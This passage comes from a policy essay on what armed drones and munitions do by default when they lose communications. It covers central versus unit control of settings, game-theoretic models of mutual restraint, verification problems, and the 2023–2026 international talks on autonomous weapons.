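Russian and Chinese rules on lost links are unknown. Russia has told other governments that its defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022. It maintains that people should keep control of such weapons but that each state should decide how. China has proposed banning a narrow class of autonomous weapons that, among other features, nobody can stop once they have started. Neither position shows which settings the armed forces load, who approves them, or whether a unit can change them. Wreckage can show that a drone was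 able to choose its own target, but not whether a general ordered that setting or a technician selected it.

### Central rules or local choice?

Units have good reasons to want control over their weapons' settings. They know which roads civilians use and what the enemy jammed yesterday, and they may die if a strike fails while headquarters considers a request. A central office that takes three months to approve an update could leave them with drones that no longer work.

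But a front-line unit suffers few of the consequences when a munition crosses a border or starts a diplomatic crisis. A brigade near the neutral country in the radar example might sensibly choose free search if it considered only its own battle, leaving the government to deal with the neighbour. This is the best argument for central control over force settings, and it applies even if the brigade is better at predicting how its weapons will behave.

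Central control also has a weakness, because a single mistake reaches every weapon. Suppose that 50 units have ten munitions each, and that any reviewer has a 2% chance of approving a setting with a serious flaw. If each unit reviews its own setting, the chance that at least one unit gets it wrong is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

but each mistake affects only ten munitions. If headquarters makes one decision for everyone, the chance of a mistake is only 2%, but it affects all 500. The average is ten flawed munitions either way. Central review is better on average only if headquarters makes fewer mistakes than the units, which it should, since it can afford far more testing. It could reduce the danger of a shared mistake by sending a new setting to a few units first.

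Movement settings and force settings can have different rules. Units could freely change movement settings, which they have to vary anyway. They could also make any force setting stricter, for instance by locking the warhead near a village, but they would need approval from above to loosen one. Officials could approve several defaults in advance, each with conditions on place and target, so a commander could choose one within minutes instead of waiting for a new review.

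The munition could enforce this by accepting a more permissive force setting only from a file with a valid digital signature from the approving office. It could also record which setting was active at launch, which would help investigators after an accident. If jamming cut a unit off from that office when it needed a signature, the unit would have to keep the stricter default and lose some strikes. The list of settings approved in advance would therefore have to cover the situations planners expect.

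This works only if the signature check stays in the weapon. A technician who replaces the whole flight computer also removes the check. Such replacements are common in Ukraine, and Hegseth's 2025 memorandum also encourages American troops to assemble drones from commercial parts and swappable software. For such drones, the people who supply warheads and fuzes may have more control than the people who write software. A fuze that will not arm without a valid signature would keep the restriction even on a drone that a unit built itself.

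## Can restraint survive competition between armed forces?

A fuze that requires a signature can stop a brigade from loosening the settings on its own munitions, but it can't stop the enemy from loosening theirs. Pessimists therefore expect restrained defaults to disappear. They argue that weapons that stop when jammed achieve less than weapons that carry on, so a force with restrained defaults is more likely to lose to one without them. Neither side can see how the other has set its weapons, so no government can rely on a promise of restraint. Each government then removes its own limits, even if all of them would prefer that everyone kept them.

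Parts of this argument already influence American policy. According to CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), the Department of War believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of competitors. In *Beyond Belief*, an article for the US Army War College, Hill and Gerras (2024) argue that moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting the development of terrible weapons. But they add that governments do better at regulating how armed forces use a technology once it has spread, especially when both sides have it. A lost-link default is a rule about use, and armed drones have already spread, so the historical record is less discouraging here than the phrase "dismal record" suggests.

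The pessimistic argument also combines pressures that have different remedies. Jamming puts a force at a disadvantage if its weapons stop when they lose contact, whatever default the enemy has chosen for its own. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes dependence on a continuous link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, and an enemy whose own weapons always stop could still exploit it. Better radios and attacks on jammers would relieve this pressure, but a treaty on defaults would not.

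The rival's default also matters because letting its weapons search freely may make it more likely to win, and because its promises are worth less if it could secretly switch to free search.

A country has less reason to copy a rival that lets its munitions search freely than it may seem. If enemy munitions start hunting for targets behind the front, the defenders need interceptors, decoys and ways to disrupt the munitions' navigation. Letting their own munitions search freely may destroy some enemy launchers, but it won't stop anything already in the air. Copying the enemy makes sense only if its attacks have made each extra strike more valuable, for instance because the defenders are losing ground.

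### When restraint fails and when it holds

Suppose two countries each decide whether to allow free search, which lets weapons that lose contact look for new targets. A country that holds back lets its weapons only return or attack a target that a person selected. If both hold back, each scores 10 points. A country loses 6 points if its rival uses free search. Using free search gains a country 4 points if the rival holds back and 6 if the rival uses it too, because extra strikes are worth more in that case. The country also loses k points through its own mistakes, such as hitting its own troops or angering an ally. These numbers are invented, so any thresholds derived from them are only illustrative.

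With k = 3, the scores are as follows, with the country's own score first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival uses free search |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10, 10 | 4, 11 |
| Country uses free search | 11, 4 | 7, 7 |

Free search gives the country a higher score whether the rival holds back (11 instead of 10) or uses free search too (7 instead of 4). The rival faces the same choice, so both use free search and score 7, although both would have scored 10 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a country that was certain its rival would hold back would score higher by using free search.

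If mistakes are more expensive, with k = 5, the game changes.

| | Rival holds back | Rival uses free search |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| Country uses free search | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

Each country now does best by matching its rival, so neither has a reason to change if both hold back or if both use free search. The result depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a country that holds back averages 10p + 4(1 − p), and one that uses free search averages 9p + 5(1 − p). Holding back is better when p is above 50%.

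For other values of k, holding back is better when

p > (6 − k) / 2

At k = 4 or below, holding back is never the better choice, however much a country trusts its rival. Above 6, holding back is better even if the rival is certain to use free search. In between, each rise of 0.5 in k lowers the confidence a country needs by 25 percentage points, so a country with a lot to lose from its own mistakes can hold back without trusting its rival much. Heavier jamming raises the confidence needed. If it adds 1 to both gains from free search, the condition becomes p > (7 − k) / 2, and at k = 5 even complete confidence only makes the two choices equal.

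A modest promise is also much easier to keep than an ambitious one. In the radar example, a sortie that lost its link was worth 1 if the munition returned, 4 under limited continuation and 5 under free search, before counting mistakes. A government that secretly allowed free search would therefore gain 4 per lost link if it had promised always to bring its munitions back, but 1 if it had promised only to avoid free search.

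In the game, each side chooses once, but countries at war make the choice again every day and can punish a rival that breaks a promise. Fear of retaliation is one reason Germany and the Western Allies did not use poison gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, although both had large stocks. A change to what a weapon does when it loses communications may be harder to punish, because soldiers may not notice it as they would a gas attack.

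### Selfish reasons to hold back

Restraint is therefore more likely to last if armed forces expect to suffer the consequences of their own mistakes. Schwencke argued in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether* (September 2026) that the American preference for keeping a person on the loop, able to supervise a weapon and step in, is "more than a normative one". Armed forces have practical reasons to want this supervision, whatever they think of the ethics.

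The most immediate risk is friendly fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed the crews. Defense One (2015) points out that the operators could at least walk up to the system and disable it. If nobody can reach a weapon, a software kill switch would help only while the link worked.

Free search makes friendly fire more likely because the front moves. Suppose a munition is set to attack any tank beyond a river, and friendly tanks cross while it is out of contact. Nobody can update its instructions, so the danger is greatest when its own side is advancing. Recognising the type of tank may not help, since Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72. A munition under limited continuation is much safer for its own side, because a person has already looked at the specific tank it will attack.

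Allies and neutral countries can also punish mistakes. In most plausible wars, the United States would depend on bases in other countries, and a host government might close them if an American munition sank one of its ferries. The evidence from the war in Ukraine is less clear. Latvia's defence minister resigned after Ukrainian drones hit the oil depot in Rēzekne, but the Baltic states have continued to support Ukraine. Governments seem willing to forgive a good deal from a country they want to win.

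A government also needs to be able to stop a war, and a ceasefire offer is worth less if munitions that nobody can contact may keep striking for hours after the ceasefire begins. According to Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype*, the retired American general David Petraeus and his co-author have warned that if one side's autonomous weapons attack at machine speed, the other side's autonomous defences may respond in kind. They want commanders to plan for the loss of communications and to program time limits, boundaries and abort conditions in advance.

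These reasons are strongest for weapons used close to friendly troops or allied territory, and much weaker deep inside enemy territory, where mistakes mostly kill the enemy's civilians. They also weaken when a government thinks it is about to lose, because it will worry less about angering a neighbour.

### How the landmine ban gave way

Recent withdrawals from the ban on anti-personnel mines show that countries can abandon an earlier promise when they feel threatened. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the 1997 Ottawa Convention in December 2025, Finland left in January 2026 and Poland in February. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had recommended withdrawal in March 2025, saying that the military threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. The convention does not let a country complete its withdrawal during a war, so Ukraine announced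 in July 2025 that it was suspending the convention instead. Other members objected that the convention does not allow suspension either.

These withdrawals support only part of the pessimists' argument. Finland joined the convention in 2012 and kept the ban for more than a decade, even though neighbouring Russia had never joined and had a large stock of mines. Russia was as free to use mines in 2012 as in 2025, but the danger of an invasion seemed much greater in 2025. The withdrawals therefore suggest that governments abandon restraint when they expect to need a weapon, and not simply because a rival has it. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay in the convention. The five countries that withdrew were reacting to the same war, so they amount to little more than one case and cannot show how often governments will react like this.

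The five countries that left the complete ban, and Ukraine, still belong to Amended Protocol II, whose rules on timers, marking and guarding are intended to stop mines from killing people after soldiers have lost control of them. Keeping these rules was partly in their own interest, because they would lay most of the mines on their own land, where their own soldiers and farmers would have to live with them. A promise that drones will never attack without a link resembles the complete ban, and it would probably fail before a promise to avoid free search, which is closer to the protocol.

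Governments that left the landmine ban also had to do so openly. Their parliaments debated withdrawal, and each withdrawal took effect six months after formal notice. But a government needs no vote or notice to change what its uncrewed weapons do by default when they lose communications.

### Why nobody can check a default

A weapon's lost-link default may be one line in a mission file. A technician can change it in minutes, and the weapon behaves as before until its link fails. A missile silo, by contrast, takes months to build, and satellites can photograph it.

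A drone's behaviour after it loses communications may not reveal its default setting. If a jammed drone flies home, its crew may have set it to return, or it may have searched for targets and found none. If it hits a lorry, an observer cannot tell whether a person had already selected that lorry. Outsiders still do not know which default the Hornet has, despite its wide use in Ukraine.

Inspectors could check the files before a war. Suppose a country secretly sets 5% of its munitions to free search and inspectors examine 20 chosen at random. The chance that they find none of the altered munitions is

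0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Examining 59 would reduce this to below 5%, which is a manageable amount of work. But the country could load different files as soon as the inspectors left. Inspectors could instead check the hardware, because a drone without a suitable sensor and processor cannot search for targets. However, limited continuation needs much of the same hardware, and guidance modules are cheap and easy to add later.

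Governments also have good reason to keep inspectors away from the software. Anyone who reads it learns how long the drone waits and where it flies when it loses contact, which would help an enemy trap it. Turkey insisted in September 2026 that nothing in a new international report on autonomous weapons should require countries to share source code or training data, according to an automatically generated United Nations transcript.

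Some public promises are too vague to check. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* quotes Britain's armed forces minister, who argued that there "must be a human in the loop" but that it must also be possible to remove the human "when required". A rival who reads both statements cannot tell what a British munition will do when someone jams it.

Checking after an incident is more realistic. Investigators can sometimes recover software from wreckage. Before a campaign, a government could deposit a digital fingerprint of every approved settings file with a neutral body. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the file that does not reveal its contents. After a disputed strike, the government could hand over the file for investigators to check against the fingerprint. A match would prove that the file existed before the campaign. To prove that the crew had loaded it, investigators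 would also need the weapon's memory, which usually does not survive self-destruction. The boats that blew themselves up in the Black Sea probably destroyed the best evidence of their settings.

### Agreements about visible behaviour

Neighbours can see where a weapon goes more easily than they can see its settings. A government could declare, for example, that its armed drones will lock their warheads and turn away if they lose contact within 20 kilometres of a neutral border. Radar operators across the border could check whether a drone turned away, but not whether its warhead was locked. Romania's request that naval drones destroy themselves before they reach its waters is also a limit based on location.

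Crossing a declared limit does not prove bad faith, since a drone with a false position may cross it unintentionally. The 39 drones that entered Estonia would have crossed any such limit. The main use of declaring one would be to oblige the government that launched the drone to explain quickly what happened.

Governments need a way to warn each other about lost weapons. Ukraine and Romania agreed on procedures for prompt warnings after the explosion in Constanța. A useful warning would give the time and place at which contact failed, the weapon's likely course, whether its warhead is locked and when any timer will go off. Enemies would find this harder than friends do, because a country that reports a lost weapon also reveals that the enemy's jamming worked. The country receiving the warning might also suspect a trick. Still, a hotline costs little and could be valuable in the first hours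 of a crisis, when both governments may want an excuse not to retaliate.

The best model for rivals is probably the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. Their warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement forbids crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. It also requires ships to keep clear of each other and use agreed signals. The two navies agreed to share information about incidents and meet every year to review them.

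The agreement dealt with behaviour that the other crew could see, and both navies benefited because either could lose a ship in a collision. It did not limit either side's weapons or provide for inspectors. The harassment did not end, and in 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea. But serious incidents became less common, and the annual meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

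In 2021 Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the revision of Directive 3000.09, and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement for autonomous vehicles similar to the 1972 one. It would need an important change for lost links, because a drone that has lost contact has nobody to answer a radio call as a ship's captain would. The drone could instead broadcast that it has lost its link and is following a conservative default. American air traffic rules already reserve a transponder code, 7400, for uncrewed aircraft that lose their link. Armed drones could use something similar on peacetime patrols, but hardly in battle, where the broadcast would help the enemy shoot them down. The 1972 agreement likewise helped two navies that were not at war.

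Shared testing standards would help prevent accidents that look like broken promises. If a software fault makes a munition attack the wrong target, the other side may think its owner broke a promise deliberately. Testers could cut the link at several points in the flight, add false satellite signals, and count how often the weapon attacks something nobody selected. Allies could share the results, but rivals could agree only on the method because the results would reveal weaknesses. The tests would not prove which default a country uses.

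### What governments have agreed so far

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. It is not legally binding. Under it, governments should be able to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating a system. It does not specify what should happen when the order to deactivate cannot reach the weapon.

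Support for such statements seems to be shrinking. At the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China were not among them. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the document from the previous summit in Seoul. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries.

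The most relevant wording comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which includes Amended Protocol II. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would have had governments ensure that someone could deactivate these weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons could destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. It also called for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of attacks.

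The draft did not mention lost communications, and the words "and/or" would let a government follow the text by choosing remote deactivation without a self-neutralisation mechanism. An operator usually needs a link to deactivate a weapon, so jamming would make remote deactivation useless, whereas a self-neutralisation mechanism does not need a link. A small change would close this gap by requiring a weapon to break off or neutralise itself whenever nobody can deactivate it in time.

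The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Russia, the United States and others had weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The report still affirms the need for human control and judgement, but it no longer mentions predictability, reliability or the design and development of weapons. In the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged governments to keep a provision on being able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. The organisation does not list that provision among the losses, so it probably survived in some form.

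Shortly before the report's adoption, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record how the group had understood its definition of these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, he distinguished between attacking a particular formation that people have identified and attacking a class of targets from which the weapon makes its own choice. The definition covers only weapons capable of choosing their own targets within a class. This distinction is close to the one between limited continuation and free search.

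He also explained that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition with a free search mode would therefore count as autonomous even if its crew had set it to return. This makes checking slightly easier, because inspectors would need to establish only whether the mode exists, not whether anyone has switched it on. However, governments disagree about what follows from the report. Turkey held that the report does not require constant direct human control. Russia told a later meeting that each state should decide the form of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Given this disagreement, the question that ends the full title of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", seems fair.

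Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This limit would have been especially useful when a weapon lost communications. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to restore it. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to civilian use. A weapon that lost contact while the soldiers were aboard could not learn of the change, but a military radar would very probably still be a military objective when the weapon arrived.

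By September, 76 countries supported negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 members (about 55%). But the convention decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. When the review conference met in Geneva in November, a majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last morning. At about two o'clock, the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three the text contained neither.

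The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, considers this a failure. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might view it less favourably, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold seems closer to the truth if the aim was a binding limit, since Russia and the United States can each block one again in 2028. A narrow rule on lost communications might still have a better chance than a general ban, because it would leave governments free to build autonomous weapons and would also protect their own troops.

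Løvold expects governments that want binding rules to pursue them outside the convention. Supporters of the landmine ban did this in the 1990s, after talks under the convention had produced only Amended Protocol II. They got a much stronger treaty, but Russia, China and the United States never joined it. If those three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, its members would have to keep their defaults restrained while facing rivals that had made no such commitment.
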